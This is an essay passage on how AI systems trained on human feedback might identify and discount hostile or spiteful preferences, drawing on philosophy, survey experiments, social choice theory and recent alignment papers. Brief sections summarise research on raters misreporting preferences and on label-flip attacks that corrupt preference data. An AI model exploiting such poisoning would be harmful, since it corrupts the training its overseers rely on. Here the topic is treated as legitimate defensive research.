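Harsanyi's, Dworkin's and Baker's proposals all require someone to decide which preferences to exclude. A system that served informed preferences might not need anyone to make that decision. If people are hostile only because of false beliefs, their hostility should disappear once the system corrects for those beliefs. Experiments give this idea some support, mainly for hostility that comes from fear of what the other side is about to do.

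### From true preferences to extrapolated volition

Harsanyi called informed preferences a person's "true" preferences, and added that the person must be in a fit state of mind to choose. He evidently didn't expect these conditions to remove all hostile preferences, since he excluded antisocial preferences as a separate step.

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for single desires that he called "cognitive psychotherapy" (quoted in Adler 2016, *Aggregating Moral Preferences*). The person confronts a desire with relevant information repeatedly and as vividly as possible. Frank, who wants the immigrant families to stay in the worst flats, would repeatedly picture a family's phone call to a landlord, the landlord's false claim that the vacant flat is taken, and the child's damp bedroom. Brandt would call Frank's wish irrational only if it faded, so even a nasty wish could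 pass the test.

The most ambitious proposal comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agree. In one example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as something Fred really wants. Fred needn't learn anything new about Steve for this to work, but he does need to want to be a better person, whereas Frank may be happy as he is.

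Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice through this process. The other 80% wouldn't vote for their own misery, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions. He calls this "a real possibility" under his proposal.

He still refuses to prevent it by writing in a bill of rights or by extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred, because programmers would then be imposing their own judgment on humanity. He expects that he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. He thinks most people probably do want to be better, though he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless. As a safeguard he considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off but not change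 its plans. So a proposal meant to avoid moral lists may still need a person to reject bad results.

### What facts can and can't change

Russell's formula adds a person's own well-being to someone else's well-being multiplied by a caring factor. Suppose the council plans to move the families to better flats, which would raise their well-being by 5 without reducing the neighbours' own well-being. Harriet, who worries about order, cares a little about the families (a factor of 0.1) but thinks they will bring crime to her street. Frank doesn't want them to catch up with him (a factor of −0.6), and he thinks their present flats are nearly as good as the new ones. The numbers are illustrative.

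| | Change Harriet or Frank expects in own well-being | Change expected in the families' well-being | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet, mistaken | −2 | +5 | −2 + 0.1 × 5 = −1.5 |
| Harriet, informed | 0 | +5 | 0 + 0.1 × 5 = +0.5 |
| Frank, mistaken | 0 | +1 | 0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6 |
| Frank, informed | 0 | +5 | 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3 |

After learning the facts, Harriet supports the plan, while Frank opposes it five times as strongly as before because he now knows how much the families stand to gain. Information removes hostility like Frank's only if it also changes the caring factor, which is presumably why Brandt wanted the information to be vivid and repeated.

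People high in RWA tend to see the world as dangerous, and people high in SDO tend to see it as a ruthless contest. Both views include ordinary factual beliefs. Harriet may think burglaries have doubled when they have fallen, and Frank may think every flat the families get is one fewer for people like him, even though 40 stand empty. But the belief that society is falling apart is partly an attitude, because two people with the same figures on divorce and churchgoing can disagree about whether the figures show decay or freedom. Similarly, someone who says "it's a dog-eat-dog world" may be making a checkable claim about how often strangers cheat each other, but they may also be expressing a decision never to be the one who loses, which statistics can't refute.

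Even when correcting people's beliefs does change these attitudes, the change may be slow. The New Zealand equations imply that if a correction permanently lowered perceived danger by one unit, RWA would eventually fall by about 0.75. The same fall in perceived competition would lower SDO by about as much. More than half of the drop in SDO would happen within two years, but RWA would take over eight years to make half of its drop. These estimates assume that the worldviews cause the attitudes and that nothing else changes, which the survey couldn't establish.

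### Telling people the truth about their opponents

The most direct experiments are about US party politics, not RWA or SDO. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) asked Democrats and Republicans how much they supported political violence and how much they thought the other party did. Their guesses about the other party were 245% to 442% too high. If the true figure were 5 out of 100, they would have guessed between about 17 and 27.

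In two experiments, the researchers showed randomly chosen participants the true figure next to their own guess. These participants reported less support for violence, or less willingness to take part in it, than a control group. Mernyk and colleagues report reductions of 37% and 44% in their preprint. People with the most exaggerated guesses changed the most, and in the second experiment the effect was still present a month later. But participants who saw the true figure disliked the other party as much as the control group did.

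Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, offer an explanation. Someone who values fair elections may still be willing to rig one if he thinks the other side will do it first. In their survey of 1,973 partisans, the more people believed their opponents were willing to break democratic norms, the more willing they were to break them too. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, the team asked participants about the other party's commitment to democracy and gave the true answer after each question. Participants became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them. In a post about the study, the team reports that participants also felt warmer towards the other party, which Mernyk and colleagues didn't find.

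These participants resemble Harriet more than Frank. They wanted fair elections all along, and learned that they didn't need to cheat to protect themselves.

The same approach has worked in a much more violent conflict. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes an experiment in which Jewish and Arab citizens learned that the other group overwhelmingly opposed violence, and became more opposed to it themselves. The approach can also reduce contempt. In *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions*, American partisans dehumanised their opponents less after learning that their opponents dehumanised them less than they had thought, and the effect remained a week later.

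The largest test had more modest results. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 25 short treatments, including the one by Braley's team, on 32,059 Americans and surveyed some of them again two weeks later. The last column of the table shows the average for all the retested treatments that had worked at first.

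| Attitude, scored 0 to 100 | Average in the control group | Largest fall | Treatment that produced it | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animosity towards the other party | 68.1 | 10.5 | Video of people bonding despite political differences | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 5.8 | Correcting beliefs about the other party's support for such practices | 7% |
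| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 2.8 | Video correcting beliefs about how extreme and contemptuous the other party is | 53% |

Treatments that reduced animosity didn't reliably reduce support for violence (the effects correlated at −0.02). Writing about a likeable member of the other party made people less hostile to that party but more supportive of undemocratic practices. A company that measured only how warmly its raters felt towards the families could therefore miss a change in how the raters were willing to see the families treated.

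Two of the treatments give Brandt some indirect support. The video of people bonding reduced animosity by 10.5 points, while a chatbot that corrected people's beliefs about the parties' policies reduced it by 3.3. Vivid examples may change feelings more than figures do, although the treatments differed in many other ways.

Other researchers doubt that corrections do much. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, followed 9,810 people and found that each person's beliefs about the other party varied a great deal over time. Beliefs held so weakly are unlikely to be a major cause of hostility. The researchers also reviewed 67 earlier statistical tests and judged the evidence weak. In their own experiments on 2,846 people, corrections had no consistent effect on animosity or on support for violence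 or undemocratic practices.

James Druckman worked with Mernyk on the 2022 study. His later paper, *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (2023), reports that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

Accurate information can change partisans' beliefs a lot, but their feelings change less readily. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment in which some of 871 Republicans received accurate information about elections just before the 2024 vote. Their belief that American elections are honest rose by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect was still there two weeks later. In the University of Michigan's *Challenging Political Stereotypes*, people still felt much warmer towards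 their own party than towards the other after researchers had corrected their beliefs about the other party.

### A weekend of discussion

Correcting a belief takes minutes and is hardly reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls, which come closer. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants then meet to question experts and talk in moderated small groups, and the organisers survey them again afterwards.

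In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend called America in One Room, and surveyed a control group that stayed at home. Participants' opinions on policy became less polarised, and Democrats and Republicans felt much warmer towards each other. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live in it roughly halved. A year later, participants still voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

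This is encouraging, but it is hard to tell what reflection contributed. Participants learned facts, but they also spent days with their opponents while moderators kept the discussion civil. A Republican who stopped supporting the immigration policy may have decided that it was impractical, without becoming any less hostile to immigrants. The result a year later concerned voting, so it doesn't show that the warmer feelings lasted.

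### Caligula and the advisers

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the facts and his aims are perfectly consistent, and his knowledge of pain only helps him cause it. So information and consistency don't logically rule out cruelty. Psychologists would have to find out whether any real person would still be cruel after Brandt's treatment.

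Some philosophers think full rationality requires more than this. As Adler explains, Michael Smith argues that a desire is rationally justified only if other people could also see the justification. If so, fully rational people would all end up with the same desires, and Caligula would be irrational.

Adler thinks it is equally reasonable to accept or reject this view, because the ordinary idea of rationality doesn't clearly include such a requirement. He imagines Sarah, who favours much higher taxes for the sake of equality, even if they substantially reduce total well-being, because this fits the values her parents taught her. Someone with different parents could be as well informed, impartial and consistent as Sarah and still disagree with her. Adler finds it hard to believe that any ideal adviser would prefer more babies to be tortured, but easy to believe that ideal advisers would disagree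 about whether physical injury, loss of liberty or pain is worst.

Disagreement of this kind could leave an AI with little guidance. Adler considers rules for combining advisers' rankings of more than two options, where advisers might rank the options in any way. He proves that only one rule treats all advisers equally, follows them when they agree and compares two options only by how advisers rank those two. Under that rule, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every adviser thinks so. Suppose an AI consulted idealised versions of the 100 raters about the fair, disparaging and evasive answers. If 99 preferred the fair answer to the disparaging one and Caligula preferred the reverse, the rule would rank neither above the other.

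Adler requires advisers to be impartial as well as informed, which would exclude Caligula. That is sensible, but it relies on impartiality rather than information to exclude the cruelty, and someone still has to decide what counts as impartial.

### Hostility that people want to keep

David Althaus, who researches risks of extreme suffering, argues that some hostility might survive even a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully before making irreversible decisions. He worries most about malevolent traits, such as sadism, and about ideological fanaticism. Some people with sadistic urges would give them up if they could, but others approve of theirs and regard empathy as weakness. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid doubt and treat doubters as evil. Many also teach that wrongdoers ought to suffer, so a fanatic can regard hurting people as a moral duty.

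Someone who refuses to reflect might still change if he did. A fanatic who hates a minority because of a conspiracy that never happened might not hate it if he knew the truth. But Yudkowsky wants the AI to consider only the desires that a person would want it to consider. A fanatic could ask it to leave out his doubts, and a proud sadist could ask it to keep his cruelty. The hostility stays if the AI agrees, but if it refuses, its programmers have decided which wishes count, which Yudkowsky hoped they wouldn't have to do.

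Yudkowsky is more hopeful. He argues that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and that people now look back with horror on practices that once seemed normal, such as slavery. He also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of getting their AI wrong. He argues that they would want an atheist in their position to consult a wiser version of himself and of all humanity, so they should do the same.

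History only partly supports this, because slavery ended through wars and laws as well as argument. The al-Qaeda example depends on people fearing that they might be mistaken, and Althaus argues that fanatics don't. Still, many hostile people are not fanatics. In the American surveys, far more people agreed with harsh statements about the country's enemies than approved of killing or harassing an opponent.

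### Why nobody has observed an idealised preference

Hostility seems to depend on factual beliefs when people think they are defending themselves or misunderstand what a policy would do. It seems to depend on them much less when people enjoy others' suffering, want to stay above them or think they deserve to be hurt. Harriet's opposition to the new flats is mostly of the first kind and Frank's is mostly of the second, but their opposition can look identical until someone gives them the facts.

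Even then, the results are hard to interpret. Suppose the company shows the 40 raters who chose the disparaging answer evidence of how the town's landlords behave, and 15 of them switch to the fair one. The 15 may have changed their minds or guessed what the company wanted. The other 25 may be hostile, disbelieve the evidence or still like the livelier writing. Another week of evidence might lead ten more to switch, or some of the 15 to switch back, and no experiment can supply every relevant fact.

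An AI could try to predict where this process would end, but nobody could check the prediction. A company can test a reward model by comparing its predictions with choices that raters make later. To test a prediction of what Frank would want after fifty years of careful thought, the company would have to wait fifty years, and his answer would also reflect everything else that had happened to him.

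## Can a machine tell a hostile preference from an ordinary one?

A company has to identify hostile preferences before it can leave them out of the count. Its raters normally reveal only which answer they chose, and different motives can lead to the same choice.

### Envy and weak caring look the same

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) proposed to "zero out" preferences such as sadism, pride and envy. He is more cautious in *Human Compatible*, where he points out that envy counteracts caring, so it is hard to distinguish someone who cares a lot but is envious from someone who cares only a little.

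The algebra is short. Take the caring-factor formula and subtract a term for envy, which grows with the neighbour's lead:

utility = own well-being + c × neighbour's well-being − e × (neighbour's well-being − own well-being)

Collecting the terms gives:

utility = (1 + e) × own well-being + (c − e) × neighbour's well-being

A person's choices show only how much of their own well-being they would give up to raise the neighbour's by one unit, which is (c − e) / (1 + e).

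Suppose Nadia has a caring factor of 0.5 and an envy factor of 0.25. She would give up (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2. Owen has a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy, so he would also give up 0.2. They make the same choices, but if a machine removed envy, the amount Nadia would give up should rise to 0.5, while Owen's should stay at 0.2.

The difference can change a decision. If ten people like Nadia live near one neighbour, the neighbour's well-being has a weight of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 without their envy. With ten people like Owen, the weight is 3. A repair that raised the neighbour's well-being by 1 and lowered a stranger's by 4 would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

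Watching more of the same choices doesn't help, and it can make a machine more confident in a mistake. Russell describes a robot whose designers assumed that a paperclip was worth at least 25 cents to its owner, when it was worth less. Each time she refuses a swap that would be a bargain at 25 cents, the robot treats the refusal as her mistake. After enough refusals, it is nearly certain that the value is exactly 25 cents. In the same way, a machine whose designers left envy out of its model would become nearly certain that Nadia's caring factor is 0.2.

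Observing people in different situations helps more. If Nadia envies her neighbour only when the neighbour is ahead, she would give up 0.5 once she is ahead herself, while Owen would still give up 0.2. But a third person, Petra, could have Owen's caring factor and also feel guilty about being ahead, losing 0.2 units of utility for each unit of her lead.

| | Caring | Envy when behind | Guilt when ahead | Would give up when behind | Would give up when ahead |
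|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Owen | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Petra | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Nadia's utility is always 1.25 times Petra's, so the two would make the same choice in every situation.

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) make the most thorough recent attempt to separate such motives. They point out that when people divide a fixed sum, giving more to a poorer partner also narrows the gap, so such experiments can't separate generosity from a dislike of inequality. In their experiment, one player chose between two random pairs of payoffs, with each payoff from 1 to 5, and the other player had no say. They then compared 526 equations to see which best explained the choices.

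Most people put some weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, and antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates suggested. Other players who tried to predict the choices initially expected people to mind being behind more, so human judges may also see more envy than there is.

These estimates depend partly on the form of the equation. Stanley and colleagues allow large payoffs and gaps to have disproportionately large effects, which helps to separate the motives. If the effects were strictly proportional, their basic equation couldn't distinguish Nadia from Petra either.

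A company could avoid the problem with a cruder filter that changes only negative totals. It would change nothing for Nadia, Owen and Petra, and would treat anyone who would pay to make a neighbour worse off as indifferent to that neighbour. The filter needs no theory of motives, but it still counts Nadia's envy, and it ignores the kindness of someone whose caring factor is 0.1 and whose envy factor is 0.4.

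It is debatable whether AI should ignore all envy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether envy includes wanting the rival not to have the good thing. A tenant who envies her neighbour's warm flat may only want one like it. The formula treats her the same as someone who would be content to see the neighbour's boiler break, because the gap closes whether she gains a warm flat or the neighbour loses one. Russell also warns that pride and envy are so common, and perhaps so important to self-esteem, that designers should think carefully before ignoring them.

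### Four reasons for one border policy

Preferences about groups are harder to interpret because they can also depend on factual beliefs and traditions. Suppose four people support a strict border policy. One expects newcomers to lower his wages, another believes they commit a lot of crime, the third wants to preserve local customs, and the fourth wants her own group to remain dominant. They all vote the same way, so we can't tell from their votes which of them is hostile.

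A researcher could ask whether they would still support the policy if one fact were different. If each had only one motive and answered honestly, the answers would be:

| Reason for support | If wages were protected | If newcomers committed little crime | If newcomers shared local customs | If newcomers could never gain equal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief about crime | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
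| Tradition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

People often have several of these motives at once. Someone who answers yes to all four questions might be hostile, or might be worried about something not in the table, such as a housing shortage.

Mistaken beliefs can also look like spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cites research showing that negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss. A resident who wrongly thinks every flat for an immigrant family means one fewer for his own children will oppose whatever helps the families. A system trained on his choices could wrongly infer that he wants the families to suffer.

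### What more evidence would cost

The easiest way to get more evidence is to ask people for their reasons. *From Weights to Words*, a 2026 paper on expressing and editing a preference model's inferences in plain language, prompts a language model to list different reasons why a large, varied group of imagined people might choose each option. If a company could read that its model had learned "prefers answers that insult poor families", it could remove that reason and keep the others.

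But people's own reports are unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped their stated preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people can't tell which text they preferred, the reasons they give afterwards are weak evidence of why they preferred it.

The reasons people give for punishment are especially doubtful. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a review which found that people explain revenge as a way to deter future harm, but when they decide how severely to punish, they pay more attention to matching the offence than to deterrence.

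Another option is to offer people choices in which they gain nothing by harming others, as in the games described earlier. In the formula, though, people choose such harm only when their envy exceeds their caring, so Nadia would pass the test. Researchers also have to either let participants lose real money or deceive them about it, and people may behave better when they know someone is watching.

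A harmful choice can have a defensible motive, such as punishing the other group for cheating in the last round. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour without wanting to hurt anyone for its own sake. It proposes filtering out human feedback that could teach spite, but acknowledges that developers still need good tests to distinguish spite from justified punishment.

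Varied scenarios are probably the most informative, but testing every combination of the four facts about newcomers would take 16 questions on border policy alone. Raters may also tire or answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating questions at a later session, changing the wording and changing the order, because a genuine preference should stay the same through all three. These checks can show that a preference is real, but not that it is benign. Frank, who wants the families to stay in the worst flats, might pass them all. A company that dropped inconsistent raters could end up with a larger share of people like him.

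Software can also look for patterns across many raters and group those who choose alike. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a pattern can predict choices well without matching any real value or social group. It recommends checking whether the pattern reappears in new samples, works on new questions and improves predictions based on a few simple facts about the person. Developers should also check any label with people before using it. Otherwise they might label a group "hostile" when its members just like short, lively answers.

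A machine also has to decide which choices are mistakes. Russell would want it to attribute a frustrated mother's slap to anger and poor self-control, not to sadism. A review on the blog TurnTrout of Russell's book objects that his approach is very sensitive to such judgements. If the model of human error is wrong, the machine will infer the wrong preferences.

### Removing preferences or removing people

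Because motives are hard to identify, a company might prefer to identify hostile people and ignore all their choices. Suppose, for illustration, that 13% of 1,000 raters are hostile. A test flags 80% of the hostile raters (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Not hostile | 87 | 783 | 870 |
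| Total | 191 | 809 | 1,000 |

The test wrongly flags only one in ten of the people who aren't hostile, but there are so many of them that they account for 87 of the 191 people flagged, a little over 45%. If only 5% of the raters were hostile, 70% of the flags would be wrong.

Removing raters can still improve the result. In the earlier example with 35% hostile raters, the disparaging answer about the flats won 59% of the choices. Removing everyone this test flags would cut that to 46%, so the fair answer would win. With 13% hostile raters, the disparaging answer's share would fall from 47% to 42%, but the fair answer would win either way.

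The strongest argument against removing people is that it also discards their judgments on unrelated matters. The 87 lose their say on everything, including which medical explanation is clearest and which recipe works. So do the 104 hostile raters, although Harsanyi argued for excluding only their ill will. Filtering individual preferences keeps their other judgments. It will also make mistakes when few preferences are hostile, but each mistake discards one of a person's choices instead of all of them.

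Even if a company gave people with high RWA or SDO scores less weight instead of removing them, the penalty would fall unevenly across groups, because these scores overlap with conservatism, religion and culture. Going by PRRI's 2025 figures, a penalty for very high RWA scorers would fall on Republicans more than three times as often as on Democrats. If the company used the child-rearing scale instead, the penalty would fall on more than half of Black Protestants, so a policy meant to protect minorities from insults could reduce the influence of Black raters.

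The penalty would also fall on people who want nothing hostile. Suppose the company reduced each rater's weight in proportion to SDO, from full weight at a score of 1 to none at 7. The retired postman, who thinks no group is better than another but dislikes government programmes, scored about 3.1 and would lose 35% of his weight. He would lose 8% if the company used only the dominance half of the scale. The dominance score would therefore be a fairer basis than the total, but his answers on one subject would still reduce the weight of his ratings on all the others.

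### Hiding a hostile preference

All of these tests become less reliable once people know their purpose. If the company discards choices made from contempt, Frank can say he chose the disparaging answer because it was shorter. If the council ignores objections to immigrants, he can ask it to favour tenants who have lived in the town for ten years. Many people want that rule for ordinary reasons, so the council can't reject it just because Frank likes it. He could also answer an SDO questionnaire as a committed egalitarian would.

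Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing training methods are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single rater can ruin the result by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

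Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate set of weights to each rater and taking the median, or middle value, for each feature. Suppose five raters' weights on respect for minorities are −2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 1.2 and the median is 2. If the first rater exaggerates and reports −10, the average falls to −0.4 but the median stays at 2. The full method also allows cautiously for uncertainty in the estimates. It is only approximately strategyproof, and only under certain assumptions about the data and the available behaviours. They prove that, without such assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with k raters can produce as little as 1/k of the best achievable total welfare.

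In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study the next step, in which a company has estimated each person's preferences and has to combine them. They prove that two procedures are strategyproof in their model. One holds a separate vote on each question and counts only which side people are on. The other lets a randomly chosen person decide. People gain nothing by exaggerating under either procedure, because neither depends on how strongly people feel.

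That is also their weakness. If most people slightly prefer an insulting answer and a small group is badly hurt by it, the small group will usually lose. In theory, there is no limit to how much worse the result can be than the best one, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in real choices about kidneys, food donations, driverless cars and chatbot answers. The proofs also cover only choices between two options. With three answers, raters can have a reason to misrank one of them, as in the example with the evasive answer.

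Other researchers treat bad feedback as sabotage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to train a chatbot directly on comparisons even if an attacker has reversed a limited number of them. In Wu's experiments with small models, it took corrupting one-sixth to one-third of the labels to halve the reward signal. But scores on the usual accuracy test hardly changed, so a company relying on that test might not notice the damage.

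These defences protect raters' true preferences from false reports, but Frank's hostile choice may be sincere. A strategyproof method would encourage him to report it honestly, and the company might then want to discount it. But the random procedure's guarantee holds only if people's weights don't depend on what they report. Once the company reduces Frank's influence because of his answers, he again has a reason to hide his preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider limits on how much any person may lose, which a company could apply without knowing anyone's motives.

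## Should the limit fall on outcomes instead, and who should set it?

A company that can't tell raters' motives apart could count every rater's choice, whatever the motive, and forbid the chatbot to give certain answers however many people want them. This output limit works like a constitutional right. The town can vote on any question, but it can't evict the immigrant families for their religion, even if the vote is 99 to one.

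A limit on outcomes can be a right, which rules out particular outcomes, or a floor, which rules out any outcome that leaves someone too badly off. Neither requires a test for spite, but as Amartya Sen showed in 1970, both can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

### Two readers and one book

Sen imagined two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than see the second man corrupted. The second man, whom later writers call Lewd, wants to read it, but would rather the prude had to.

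| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Prude's right puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Since both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, the Pareto principle puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". The rankings form a circle, so whichever option society picks, one of these principles ranks another option above it. Sen proved that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both respect unanimous wishes and give at least two people one protected choice each.

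The circle exists because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and nobody would object. An input filter that ignored preferences about other people would remove the paradox. A company that relies on rights instead has to accept that Lewd reads the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. Vallentyne's rule and Chang's compromise let unanimous preferences win, so under either one Prude would read it.

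Allan Gibbard suggested that people would sometimes waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which is what Prude likes least, so Prude has a reason to waive the right not to read it. That seems fair between two consenting adults, though somebody might have to check that Prude actually read the book.

The paradox is a bigger problem when rights restrain a busybody like Harriet than when they restrain a bully like Frank. Harriet wants the families to come to church, and a mother in one of them might want Harriet to give up drinking. Both might prefer a swap to being left alone, but rights give them that swap only if they can agree on it. Frank wants the families to have the worst flats and the families don't, so a right that protects them overrides his wish but not a unanimous one.

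### What a floor protects

In the earlier example, ten residents each have a well-being of 5 and a caring factor of −0.6 towards one outsider. Policy P gives the outsider a decent flat, policy Q turns him away, and a new policy, R, gives him a poor flat and a well-being of 3. The numbers are illustrative and cover everything, including the hostility.

| | Each resident's utility | Outsider's utility | Total |
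|---|---|---|---|
| P: decent flat | 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 | 5 | 25 |
| R: poor flat | 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 3.2 | 3 | 35 |
| Q: turned away | 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 5 | 0 | 50 |

Q has the largest total. Now suppose the town first rules out any policy that leaves someone's utility below 3, and then picks the policy with the largest total from the rest. It picks R, which gives the outsider a roof but lowers the residents' satisfaction by 18 units.

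The floor also rules out P. The residents hate to see the outsider well housed, so their utility under P is only 2, and the floor perversely protects them from his good fortune. The town can avoid this by basing the floor on people's own well-being, such as their housing, income and safety. P is then allowed, but the town still picks R, since every unit the outsider gains lowers the total by 5. The floor limits the damage that hostility can do, but hostility still decides everything above it, so he will end up exactly on the floor wherever the town sets it. An input filter that set the caring factors to zero would have given him the decent flat.

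Another rule picks the policy under which the worst-off person does best. The lowest utility is 2 under P, 3 under R and 0 under Q, so this rule also picks R. It would still pick R with a million residents instead of ten, which is valuable protection for a small minority. But its choice also depends on how strongly people hate. With a caring factor of −2, the residents' utility would be −5 under P, −1 under R and 5 under Q. The rule would then pick Q and turn the outsider away, because their resentment would make the residents the worst-off people under P and R.

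John Rawls, the philosopher best known for giving priority to the worst off, avoided this result by measuring people's position by their rights, income and opportunities instead of their satisfaction. On that measure the residents are never badly off, and the rule picks P. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he held that someone who enjoys seeing others have less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. So the worst-off rule fully protects the outsider only if the measure already excludes hostility, and excluding it is itself an input filter.

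### Harm-bounded alignment

Researchers have turned both rules into ways of training AI. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a reward model to each group it detects among the raters and trains the chatbot to improve its responses for the group it serves worst. If hostile raters form one of the groups, the method will train the chatbot to satisfy them too.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a version with floors, which they call harm-bounded alignment. They estimate each person's preferences and calculate how well a model would serve that person over all the questions it is likely to face. A model that picks between two answers at random scores zero, so a negative score means the model serves that person worse than random choice would. The method finds the model with the highest total score among those that leave nobody below a chosen floor.

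The floor works by changing people's weights in the total. A weight of w becomes w + η, where η is zero unless that person would otherwise fall below the floor. A designer can set the floor at zero, let each person lose a small fraction of the most they could have gained, or set it as high as the worst-off person's score can go. Groups can have floors too, based on their members' average preferences.

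The team tested the method on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Some people did worse than a coin toss when the model maximised the total, when it used ordinary RLHF, and when a randomly chosen person decided. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that drop came from a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making everyone else worse off.

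In this method, "harm" means not getting what one wants, even if that is something hostile. Suppose the question about the flats were the only one, and the chatbot gave the fair answer with probability t. A rater who preferred the fair answer by s units would score s × (t − ½), and one who preferred the disparaging answer by the same amount would score s × (½ − t). If neither score may fall below zero, t has to be ½, so the chatbot would have to disparage the families half the time.

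The result is less absurd if the floor applies to a person's total over many questions. Suppose Frank gains 3 from good answers about recipes and medicines and loses 1 when the chatbot is fair about the flats. He is still 2 above the floor, so it doesn't protect his hostility. But a daughter in one of the families might gain the same 3 and lose 2 when the chatbot calls her family dirty. She is still 1 above the floor, so it doesn't protect her from the insult. A floor on the total ensures that the system serves her tolerably well overall, but to give her a right not to be demeaned, the company needs a separate rule about that answer.

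Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much one person's preferences may harm everybody else. It would curb a few hostile people in a friendly town. In the town with ten hostile residents, it could backfire by treating the outsider as the source of the harm when he is the victim, because giving him a decent flat leaves everybody else 30 units worse off than turning him away.

### The rules developers publish

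Developers already combine fixed rules with preferences. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Businesses and users can change lower-level rules but not "root" rules, which include a ban on hateful content about groups defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and similar traits. The ban covers insults and demeaning language, so it rules out the disparaging answer about the flats even if every rater prefers it.

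In the document's examples, a model should refuse to write an advertisement for a flatmate that says "no white people", but it may write one that says "no parents". It shouldn't ask users for their motives before deciding whether to help, but it should consider any they volunteer. It may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who is just curious, but not for someone who has said he wants to build one. The document therefore mainly limits outputs, with a small input filter for stated bad intentions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully behave as it describes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, that dealt largely with teenagers, and the notes mention no change to the ban on hateful content.

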